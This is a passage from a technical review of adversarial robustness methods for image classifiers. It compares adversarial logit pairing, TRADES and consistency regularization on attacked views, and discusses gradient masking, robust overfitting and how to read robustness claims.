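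Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The released model was also not trained in the way they mainly recommend. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was trained to classify only clean images, and that attacked images entered its training only through the pairing penalty. Engstrom and colleagues therefore showed that the released model was not robust, but they did not show whether ALP adds anything to adversarial training.

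Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination. They compared a weak attack (10 PGD steps from one starting point) with a strong one (400 larger steps, repeated from 100 random starting points). The table shows accuracy under each attack on 1,000 test images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, weak attack | strong attack | Tiny ImageNet, weak attack | strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
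| Clean images, with ALP penalty | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half attacked images | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with ALP penalty | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Attacked images only, with ALP penalty | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

When half the training images were attacked, the ALP penalty added 3 to 4 points of accuracy under the strong attack. When all of them were attacked, the penalty changed the result by two or three images out of 1,000. On Tiny ImageNet, training only on attacked images without the penalty worked better than training on half attacked images with it, so the penalty was less useful than more adversarial training. A separate ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8% accuracy under the weak attack to 3.6% under the strong one. Mosbach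 and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real robustness or would also disappear under a better attack.

Clean logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, so it is not consistency regularization despite the similar name. The two images usually show different classes, and matching their logits can't help classification, so Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty worked by keeping all logits small. Penalizing the size of the logits directly gave slightly better results on MNIST. Clean logit pairing had 62.4% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step attack, but this fell to 4.1% when Mosbach and colleagues used 200 larger steps and 10,000 starting points.

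*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that ALP works partly by regularizing the logits. If so, consistency between the two views does not account for all of ALP's real gains.

### Gradient masking

A model can perform well under attack because the attack fails to find damaging perturbations that exist within the limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this gradient masking and defines it as a mismatch between the gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

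Suppose an attacker can move an image up to 8 units in one direction. The loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 0.4 at 2 units, drops to 0.2 at 4 units, and climbs to 3 at 8 units, where the predicted class is wrong. An attack that starts at the original image and takes small steps gets stuck on the low peak at 2 units, so the evaluation counts the image as robust. An attack that starts at 5 units, or takes steps large enough to cross the dip, finds the error.

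A consistency penalty can produce this kind of surface because training measures disagreement only at the perturbation its own attack finds. Training can lower the penalty either by keeping the model's prediction stable everywhere within the limit, or by making the loss so flat or bumpy near the training image that a short search ends at a harmless perturbation. The training loss can't be used to tell which of these has happened.

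Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss close to images and found that ALP sometimes made it lower and bumpier. Their attack needed more steps against the ALP model than against an ordinary one, but it reached nearly the same success rate. Mosbach and colleagues saw similar distortion with clean logit pairing, and for some images their attack succeeded from only a few of its 10,000 starting points.

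TRADES can have the same problem, despite its better theoretical basis. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 models several times with identical settings and different random seeds. These are two of the runs:

| Run | 10-step PGD | Square Attack, no gradients | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
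| Unstable | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable model looks better under PGD alone, but it is half as accurate as the stable one under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses less information than PGD and should be weaker, so its success against the unstable model is strong evidence of gradient masking.

At these settings, all ten runs were unstable with β at 1, seven with β at 3, and none with β at 6. Larger batches and lower learning rates also made training more stable. During unstable periods, accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones, which suggests that the model had learned to defeat the specific attack used in training. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to comparing two predictions, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the attacked prediction with a label. Some runs recovered without intervention.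 For the rest, they recommend adding random noise to the inputs when a measure of masking gets too high.

### How to read a robustness claim

A robust accuracy figure means little without the details of the attack. The number of steps is the easiest detail to check. The ALP result relied on attacks of at most ten steps, and longer attacks broke the released model. TRADES with β at 6 scored 56.61% under 20 steps and 56.43% under 1,000, so the extra steps barely lowered its accuracy. Step size and random restarts matter too. Mosbach and colleagues searched for the best step size instead of using the default, and found that some models required many restarts.

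More attack steps don't help if the gradient points the wrong way, so an evaluation should include an attack that doesn't use gradients. Another check is to replace the model's gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that cleans images by compressing them, and the attack performed about as well as with the real gradient. The real gradient therefore contained little information useful to the attack, and the paper attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

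The attacker should also know how the defence works and adapt to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They could circumvent it with attacks designed for that purpose. Their list of warning signs of gradient masking became a common test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients.

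Even an evaluation described as adaptive may be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that such testing cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore only a minimum standard. This includes methods that add a further consistency penalty to TRADES, because a gain under PGD alone could come from more gradient masking.

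## Matching predictions after both views are attacked

TRADES and adversarial logit pairing pull the prediction on an attacked image towards the prediction on a clean one. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) instead attack two augmented views of an image separately and penalize the difference between the predictions on them, without using the clean image in the penalty. They aimed to prevent robust overfitting, a loss of robustness late in adversarial training, and most of their reported improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from preventing it.

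### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images if they train for longer, which rarely happens with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the error under a 10-step PGD attack fell to 43.2% shortly after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), when the training schedule cuts the learning rate. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline. Larger networks made fewer errors but still got worse after their peak.

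*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to memorization. The paper compares the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, which the model got wrong most often during training, with the 10,000 easiest, which it got wrong least often. After the learning rate dropped, the model began to classify attacked versions of the hard images correctly, while its accuracy on attacked test images fell rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. Removing hard images from the training set improved robustness.

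The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint for a ResNet-18 using 1,000 held-out training images. Its test error under attack was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got when they chose the checkpoint using the test images.

Early stopping also changed how TRADES compared with ordinary adversarial training. The published TRADES error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training had an error of 42.3% at its best checkpoint, on the same network and under the same attack. But TRADES has a small lead under stronger attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) stopped both methods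 early and measured robust accuracy of 51.9% for TRADES and 50.8% for ordinary adversarial training, using AutoAttack plus a further attack.

### The dispute over augmentation

The first results from using stronger augmentation against memorization were discouraging. Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and Mixup reduced the decline, with final errors of 48.8% and 49.1%. But the errors at the best checkpoint, 46.7% and 46.3%, were no real improvement on early stopping alone.

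Gowal and colleagues tested stronger augmentations on early-stopped models. Robust accuracy was 50.8% with small shifts and flips, 50.4% with AutoAugment, 50.1% with AugMix and 47.4% with RandAugment. They used each scheme's default settings and noted that tuning might improve the results.

Tack and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a ResNet-18. Without any augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training and then fell. Crops and flips delayed the decline, and adding Cutout raised robust accuracy, though the model still overfitted eventually. Adding AutoAugment to all of these removed most of the decline and raised the peak, as measured by a 10-step PGD attack.

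They attribute the disagreement to TRADES, which they say the other groups used. In their own tests, strong augmentation made TRADES models much less confident. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3% with crops and flips and 46.0% with AutoAugment. They suspect that the augmented images act as hard examples in TRADES training and lead the model to make low-confidence predictions. Using crops and flips for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the rest raised accuracy to 48.5%.

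This explanation does not seem to fit Gowal and colleagues' results. Their score for shifts and flips, 50.80%, is the same as their score for ordinary adversarial training, while their TRADES score is 51.91%. The augmentation test therefore appears to have used ordinary adversarial training too.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups looked at different points in training. Gowal and colleagues stopped early, so an augmentation that only prevents a later decline could not help them. Tack and colleagues mainly report the end of training, where preventing the decline helps a lot. The results for colour changes fit this explanation. Random colour changes were among the most useful augmentations in Tack and colleagues' tests at the end of training. But in Gowal and colleagues' early-stopped tests, increasing the strength of the colour changes from zero to the maximum lowered robust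 accuracy from 51.5% to 49.5%.

Augmentation can also raise peak robustness if the tested model uses averaged weights, like the teacher in Mean Teacher. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that an averaged model trained with CutMix became more robust throughout training, while Cutout still led to overfitting. The same group reports in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that augmentation added 2.87 points to the previous best result of 57.20%, without outside data. According to Tack and colleagues, neither paper found a benefit from AutoAugment, so the choice of augmentation still matters.

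### The algorithm

For each training image x with true class y, the method of Tack and colleagues does the following:

1. Draw two augmentations, T₁ and T₂, from AutoAugment combined with crops, flips and Cutout, and apply each to x.
2. Attack each view separately. Ten PGD steps of 2/255 search for a perturbation δ₁ that raises the cross-entropy for class y on the first view, with no colour value moving by more than 8/255. A second search finds δ₂ for the second view.
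3. Compute the cross-entropy for class y on both attacked views and take the average.
4. Sharpen both attacked predictions with a temperature of 0.5, and compute the JS between them.
5. Add the two terms and update the weights.

Writing f̂ for the sharpened prediction, the loss is

½ [ −ln f_y(T₁(x) + δ₁) − ln f_y(T₂(x) + δ₂) ] + λ · JS( f̂(T₁(x) + δ₁), f̂(T₂(x) + δ₂) )

with λ at 1 in most experiments. Each attack tries to make its own view look less like class y. Neither tries to make the two predictions differ, so the penalty measures the disagreement that happens to result, not the largest disagreement possible within the limit.

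Suppose x shows a cat. After the attacks, the model outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship on one view and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) on the other. The cross-entropy is 0.69 on both views because it depends only on the probability of cat. The penalty also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability between dog and ship. If both predictions became (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the cross-entropy would stay the same and the penalty would fall to zero.

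Adversarially trained models are less confident than ordinary ones, so Tack and colleagues sharpen the predictions, as UDA does with its targets. In the example, sharpening changes the predictions to about (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) and (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) and raises the JS from 0.096 to 0.190. Sharpening had a small effect on accuracy. Under PGD-100, accuracy was 56.4% with a temperature of 0.5, 55.8% without sharpening and 56.0% with a temperature of 2, which makes predictions less confident.

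The penalty can also be added to other forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, each view gets the usual TRADES loss, which penalizes differences between its clean and attacked predictions, and the JS term penalizes differences between the two views' attacked predictions.

### The end of training and the best checkpoint

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images. The models without the penalty used only crops and flips, so the differences include the effect of the stronger augmentation.

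| Dataset and network | Base method | End of training: without penalty | with penalty | Best checkpoint: without penalty | with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 40.43% | 48.57% | 47.63% | 49.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 46.32% | 47.68% | 49.32% | 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 43.46% | 48.91% | 46.74% | 48.95% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Ordinary adversarial training | 45.62% | 52.36% | 51.24% | 54.08% |
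| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | TRADES | 46.17% | 51.94% | 53.02% | 53.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 19.85% | 24.55% | 25.38% | 25.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 9.63% | 15.69% | 16.03% | 16.90% |

In the first row, the method adds 8.1 points at the end of training but only 1.4 at the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone adds 7.2 points to ordinary adversarial training. Most of the 8.1-point gain therefore comes from avoiding overfitting, which a user could also do by saving an earlier copy of the weights. For TRADES on the small network, the method lowers the best accuracy by 0.3 points, although Tack and colleagues write that it consistently improves both the best and the last accuracy. Apart from the results with MART, the largest improvements at the best checkpoint are 2.8 points on the Wide ResNet and the 1.4 points in the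 first row.

Scheduling the augmentation also worked better than the penalty for TRADES. Switching from crops and flips to AutoAugment gave 48.5% at the end of training, compared with 47.7% for using AutoAugment and the penalty throughout.

Over five runs of ordinary adversarial training on the ResNet-18, accuracy at the end of training averaged 40.7% without the method and 48.9% with it. The runs varied by less than 0.3 points, so the gain is not due to chance. Tack and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the best checkpoints, so the 0.3-point loss with TRADES could be noise.

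With this method, training for too long also does less harm, which helps when labelled images are too scarce to set some aside for early stopping. Clean accuracy improved too, from 83.4% to 85.3% at the best checkpoint in the first row.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues reran the method with the original code and reported the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.7% with ordinary adversarial training and 47.7% with the consistency penalty. On a Wide ResNet, it was 51.0% without the penalty and 50.8% with it. The gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were between 0.4 and 0.6 points. Some settings must have differed from the original, because the ResNet-18 with the penalty scored only 51.7% under PGD-100, nearly six points less than Tack and colleagues reported. The rerun still supports the conclusion that the method adds little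 when training is stopped early for both models.

Results for training against perturbations of limited L2 length are more favourable. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 68.1% to 70.4%, and with ordinary adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet it rose from 34.5% to 37.0%. The Tiny ImageNet model still overfit, falling back to 33.6% by the end of training. Tack and colleagues also report an improvement of more than five points for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but their best-checkpoint figures for that model match the TRADES figures almost exactly in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.

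### PGD overstates the gain

The improvement looks larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training on the ResNet-18, the method adds 4.7 points under PGD-100 and 1.4 under AutoAttack. When the method is combined with MART, accuracy at the best checkpoint is 60.5% under PGD-100 and 49.0% under AutoAttack. MART shows a similar gap without the penalty. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large MART model that scored 71.1% under a 20-step PGD attack and 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

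Tack and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking a different network and testing their own on the perturbed images. With the penalty, accuracy on images made with PGD-100 rose from 68.3% to 74.2%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attack aimed at another network is much weaker than one aimed at the model itself. The AutoAttack results are better evidence that some of the gain is real.

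Whether a gain under PGD holds up under AutoAttack depends on the penalty. Adding a KL penalty to TRADES raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 50.8% to 53.6% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 46.3% to 43.3%. Adding a JS penalty raised both, to 55.0% and 47.7%, and squared difference did almost as well, at 54.3% and 47.3%. The KL model's average confidence on clean images was only 0.37, while the other models averaged more than 0.56. Tack and colleagues suspect that this low confidence made the KL model vulnerable to AutoAttack.

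### Attacks and corruptions absent from training

A model trained against one kind of perturbation may have little protection against others. Tack and colleagues took models trained with the limit of 8/255 per colour value and attacked them with perturbations of limited L2 or L1 length instead. They compared their method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, to reach a flatter minimum of the loss. The table shows results at the end of training on CIFAR-10:

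| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD-100, L2 limit 150/255 | PGD-100, L2 limit 300/255 | PGD-100, L1 limit 4000/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.6% | 40.4% | 52.6% | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| With AWP | 80.3% | 49.6% | 61.4% | 36.1% | 48.4% |
| With attacked-view consistency | 86.5% | 48.6% | 65.8% | 36.9% | 50.8% |

Under the L1 attack, consistency adds 13.9 points to ordinary adversarial training, but AWP adds 11.5 without any consistency penalty. Both methods limit robust overfitting, and the baseline has overfitted, so much of the improvement against unfamiliar attacks probably comes from reduced overfitting, as does the improvement against the familiar one. Consistency still beats AWP by 4.4 points under the smaller L2 attack and by about 1 to 2 points under the other two.

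The L1 attack may also have been weak. On Tiny ImageNet, doubling the L1 limit lowered the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained model only from 33.3% to 31.6%. Such a small drop may mean that the attack missed damaging perturbations, and the table has no AutoAttack results for L1 or L2.

Against the familiar perturbations, AWP leads consistency by one point under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Consistency has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, at 6 to 10 points on all three datasets. It also does better with little data, reaching 41.2% accuracy under PGD-100 with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 34.7% for AWP. Tack and colleagues attribute this lead to the varied augmentations.

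The method also helps slightly with image corruptions. On a version of CIFAR-10-C with 19 corruption types, the average error was 27.0% for ordinary training, 24.0% for adversarial training and 21.8% for adversarial training with the consistency penalty. AugMix had an error of 11% to 13% on the usual 15 types. The networks and corruption lists differ, but this can't explain the whole gap. AutoAugment also includes contrast and brightness changes, so the model trains on some of the test corruptions.

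### The cost of a second attack

The method attacks two views of every image, which doubles the computation per epoch. To compare at equal computation, Tack and colleagues cut training from 200 epochs to 100. Accuracy at the end of training barely changed, from 48.57% to 48.50% under AutoAttack and from 56.4% to 56.1% under PGD-100. The improvement over fully trained adversarial training therefore doesn't depend on extra computation.

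Ordinary adversarial training peaks shortly after epoch 100, so stopping there takes about half as much computation as the shortened consistency run. The early-stopped model had 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point lower.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work on small networks has moved only a little beyond these scores. Wang and colleagues compared methods on the same kind of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Some of the scores come from the original papers and some from reruns:

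| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 2018 | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| AWP | 2020 | 81.11% | 50.09% |
| TE | 2022 | 82.04% | 50.12% |
| ReBAT | 2023 | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RPAT | 2025 | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT# | 2026 | 82.76% | 51.65% |

The year listed for weight averaging refers to the general technique, not its use in adversarial training. The best checkpoint from Tack and colleagues would rank last in this table for robustness, at 49.05%, but first for clean accuracy.

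Several of these methods use some form of consistency. TE trains the model towards a running average of its past predictions, much like Laine and Aila's temporal ensembling. RAAT#, Wang and colleagues' own method, attacks two views, mixes the attacked images pixel by pixel, and adds a consistency penalty that pulls the prediction on the mixture towards the same mixture of the two clean predictions. Unlike Tack and colleagues' penalty, this one uses clean predictions as the reference.

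RAAT# builds on ReBAT, which treats robust overfitting as an imbalance between the model and the attacker and also averages the weights. RAAT# improves on ReBAT by 0.93 points, but the consistency penalty may not account for all of the gain, because RAAT# also uses weaker perturbations on training images close to the decision boundary.

Larger networks score much higher. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 56.9% robust accuracy with a large Wide ResNet and no extra data, and in 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues raised the best result of this kind to about 60%. Gowal and colleagues' final recipe includes the consistency penalty from TRADES, but that penalty compares a clean view with an attacked one. In their separate tests on a smaller network, switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES added 1.1 points and averaging the weights added 1.4. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images collected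 by Carmon and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%.

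## Why attacked-view consistency needs its own justification

Most of the reasons for matching predictions on clean views do not hold when the views are attacked, so matching attacked views needs its own justification. The penalty of Tack and colleagues looks like an ordinary consistency penalty with a perturbation added to each view, but they call it "highly non-trivial" whether matching predictions after an attack is useful. They give a new argument based on which wrong class the attack produces. This argument is weaker than it first appears, and in their experiments the penalty itself adds only about one point of robust accuracy.

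### Which reasons carry over

An attack within the usual limit of 8/255 preserves an image's label. A colour value of 100 stays between 92 and 108, and a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Cutout and colour inversion change an image far more. If preserving the label were enough to justify a consistency penalty, attacked views would be easier to justify than most augmented ones.

UDA and AugMix draw augmentations independently of the model, so their effect on the prediction is partly random. One crop might hide a cat's ears and make the model less sure, while the next shows them. Matching predictions over many such draws extends the model's correct predictions on easy views to harder ones. An attack instead uses the current weights and the true label to compute a perturbation that raises the loss. Its effects don't cancel over repeated draws, because every attack pushes the prediction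 away from the same correct class.

Suppose a linear model with two classes computes the score 2a − b from two input values a and b, and predicts "cat" when the score is positive. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.3, the most damaging attack on any cat image is to lower a and raise b by 0.3, which subtracts 0.3 · (2 + 1) = 0.9 from the score. Two views of a cat image with scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would then have attacked scores of 0.3 and −0.1. The second view is now misclassified, although the difference between the two scores is still 0.4.

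In this model, a squared-difference penalty on the two attacked scores is therefore identical to the clean penalty, and it does not weaken the attack. A penalty that compares each view with its own attacked copy equals 0.9², or 0.81, and falls only if the attack becomes less effective. In a neural network, by contrast, the best perturbation depends on the image, so matching attacked views could add something beyond the clean penalty. The linear case shows that a justification has to explain what it adds.

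Clean methods also often have a reason to trust one prediction more than the other. FixMatch takes its label from the less distorted view, and Mean Teacher takes its target from averaged weights. When the same attack has damaged both views, neither is a better teacher. The penalty can then reward a shared mistake. Suppose an image shows a cat, and the model outputs either (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship on each attacked view. With the sharpening temperature of 0.5 and the penalty weight of 1 that Tack and colleagues use, the loss is:

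| Top class on the two attacked views | Average cross-entropy | JS penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Cat and dog | 1.26 | 0.60 | 1.87 |
| Dog and dog | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The penalty is 0.60 lower than in the middle row whether both predictions are right or both are wrong. It pulls the correct prediction towards "dog" as strongly as it pulls the wrong one towards "cat". Only the cross-entropy, which uses the label, is lower when both predictions are right than when both are wrong.

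Agreement between attacked views is also a weaker condition than robustness. A robust model predicts the same class on a view with and without the attack. If it does so on two views, and the clean views agree, then the attacked views must agree too. But attacked views can also agree when the model isn't robust, as the last row of the table shows. The split of robust error into natural and boundary error therefore supports the clean-to-attacked comparison in TRADES, but does not directly support a comparison between two attacked views.

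### The runner-up argument

Tack and colleagues argue that an attack's outcome contains information about the image. Among the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the model misclassified, 77.45% were assigned to the wrong class that had the highest predicted probability on the clean input. An even spread across the nine wrong classes would put about 11% in each.

Tack and colleagues connect this to "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong classes. If a model gives a cat photograph an 8% chance of being a dog and a 0.1% chance of being a ship, those probabilities reflect that this cat looks a little like a dog. The resemblance should survive a crop or a change of colour. From this, they conclude that attacks on two views of the same photograph should also lead to similar predictions, and that a penalty can train the model to make them similar.

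This argument does not depend on having a teacher. Predictions on two attacked views of an image can both be wrong about the class and still give information about which classes the image resembles. The cross-entropy loss corrects the class, and the consistency penalty makes the remaining probabilities agree.

### Why attacks tend to reach the runner-up

How the attack works helps explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The attack raises −ln f_y, where f_y is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the raw score of a wrong class equals that class's current probability. If the model gives a cat image probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for ship, the gradient at the clean image weights the dog score three times as heavily as the ship score.

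The dog score also starts closer to the cat score, trailing it by ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, while the ship score trails by 1.79. For the attack to end in "ship", it has to raise the ship score by at least 1.10 more than the dog score. Ordinary untargeted attacks should therefore end in the runner-up class much more often than chance, whether or not matching attacked views is useful. This is an inference from the form of the attack, and Tack and colleagues did not test it.

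The runner-up class can be read from the clean prediction without an attack, and a penalty between two clean predictions already rewards agreement about it. If this information were the whole benefit, matching clean views should work at least as well as matching attacked ones. Matching clean views worked worse in the experiments, so the 77.45% figure cannot by itself explain the advantage of attacked views.

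The other 22.55% of the misclassified images could be more revealing, because the attack led the model to a class it had not ranked second on the clean image. That class might reflect a real resemblance or just a quirk of the current weights. A real resemblance would be more likely if separate attacks on two views of an image usually led to the same unexpected class. Tack and colleagues report only the overall share, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

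An attack might instead help by making existing disagreements larger. Suppose two clean predictions are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). They disagree about the runner-up, but their JS divergence is only 0.019 because both wrong classes have little probability. If attacks turn them into (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the JS divergence rises to 0.096, so the same disagreement has a much bigger effect on training.

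Enlarging the small probabilities would explain an advantage for attacked views even if the attack revealed nothing new. Dividing the clean scores by a temperature above 1 also enlarges them, and takes almost no extra computation. Comparing a penalty that uses these rescaled scores with one that uses attacked views would show whether the attack does more than amplify. Without that comparison, amplification is only a possible explanation.

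### Clean, one-sided and two-sided penalties

The best evidence for matching attacked views is an experiment in which Tack and colleagues changed which views the penalty compares. Every model trained on attacked images with AutoAugment, and every penalty used JS:

| Views in the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Both clean | 88.01% | 53.11% |
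| One clean, one attacked | not reported | 53.20% |
| Both attacked | 86.45% | 56.38% |

The consistency penalty on clean views raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, even though the model was also training on attacked images. One plausible reason is that the penalty favors stable clean predictions even when they depend on details that an attacker can easily change.

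Attacking only one view did almost as badly. TRADES compares an image with an attacked copy of that same image, but here the two views also differ in their augmentation, so the penalty trains the model to ignore both the augmentation and the attack. Tack and colleagues note that a method for adversarial training without labels uses this kind of penalty.

Attacking both views raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 1.2 points compared with no penalty, and by more than 3 points compared with the other two pairings. It also raised clean accuracy by one point. The choice of views matters, and the results for clean consistency would have poorly predicted the effect of attacking both views.

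The comparison covers only one network and one dataset, and it uses only PGD-100. Gains under PGD can shrink or vanish under AutoAttack, sometimes because of gradient masking, so AutoAttack results for all four rows would be much stronger evidence.

The attacked penalty's advantage over the clean penalty doesn't depend on sharpening, which the clean penalty's formula doesn't include. Without sharpening, the attacked penalty still beat the clean one by 2.7 points, but its gain over plain adversarial training fell by about half, to 0.6 points. A temperature of 0.8 gave 56.22%, and a temperature of 5, which flattens the predictions heavily, gave 55.57%.

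### How much the penalty adds

Tack and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, and the average error on a version of CIFAR-10-C with 19 corruption types:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with crops and flips | 44.86% | 24.03% |
| Cutout added | 49.95% | 24.05% |
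| AutoAugment added | 55.18% | 23.38% |
| Attacked-view penalty added | 56.38% | 22.06% |

Augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained under PGD-100, and the penalty for the other 1.2. That is about 10% of the gain, an even smaller share than the 12% to 22% in AugMix. Most of the improvement at the end of training comes from attacking more varied images.

For corruptions, however, the penalty accounts for 1.3 points of the 2.0-point drop in error. Adding it to AutoAugment reduced the error on all 19 corruption types, while AutoAugment alone had improved on the baseline for only 13. The attacked-view penalty may therefore do relatively more for corruption robustness than for the adversarial robustness it was designed to improve.

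The 1.2-point gain under PGD-100 is probably real. Five runs of the full method averaged 56.24% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If runs without the penalty vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, a quarter of the observed gain. However, Tack and colleagues report no repeated runs with AutoAugment alone. Their single baseline result of 44.86% is 0.8 points below the average of five repeated baseline runs, a gap three times the standard deviation of those runs. Single results may therefore vary more than the published standard deviations suggest.

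In the TRADES experiments, adding the JS penalty to TRADES with AutoAugment raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 points at the end of training, while adding the KL penalty lowered it by 2.8. The runner-up argument can't explain this difference, because its reason for making attacked predictions agree applies equally to both penalties.

The rerun by Wang and colleagues is a second comparison with matched augmentation. It found a gain of about one point on a ResNet-18 and none on a Wide ResNet. Every model used only crops and flips, which probably explains much of the difference from the original scores. As in the ablation, any gain from the penalty alone was small, and the Wide ResNet result raises doubts about whether it holds on larger networks.

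### Attacking the views in AugMix

If matching predictions on attacked views were enough, AugMix's loss should also work when its three views are attacked. Tack and colleagues tried this with one view made by crops and flips and two made by AutoAugment. They attacked each view separately and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the three predictions. They kept AutoAugment instead of AugMix's mixed images because the two performed similarly in adversarial training.

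| Training | Best accuracy under PGD-100 | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with crops and flips | 52.67% | 44.86% |
| Attacked AugMix loss | 52.87% | 48.08% |
| Two-view attacked penalty | 57.39% | 56.38% |

The three-view loss reduced overfitting a little and barely changed the best accuracy. At the end of training, its accuracy was 7.1 points lower than that of adversarial training with AutoAugment and no penalty. Tack and colleagues suspect that the weakly augmented view is the cause, and that a consistency penalty in adversarial training should leave such views out.

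The classification loss is another possible cause. AugMix applies the label only to the lightly augmented image. If the attacked version does the same, the model never learns labels for attacked AutoAugment images, whereas it does in the two-view method. Tack and colleagues give the formula for the three-way penalty but don't say which images enter the classification loss, so we can't tell from the result which explanation is right. Either way, agreement between attacked views was not enough for a large gain.

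### A clean teacher for attacked images

In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) give a broader reason for using consistency in adversarial training, which is that consistency methods and adversarial training both aim to keep predictions stable. They sort earlier remedies for robust overfitting by whether they compare a clean view with an attacked one, two attacked views, or two clean views. They conclude that consistency is the common mechanism behind many of these remedies.

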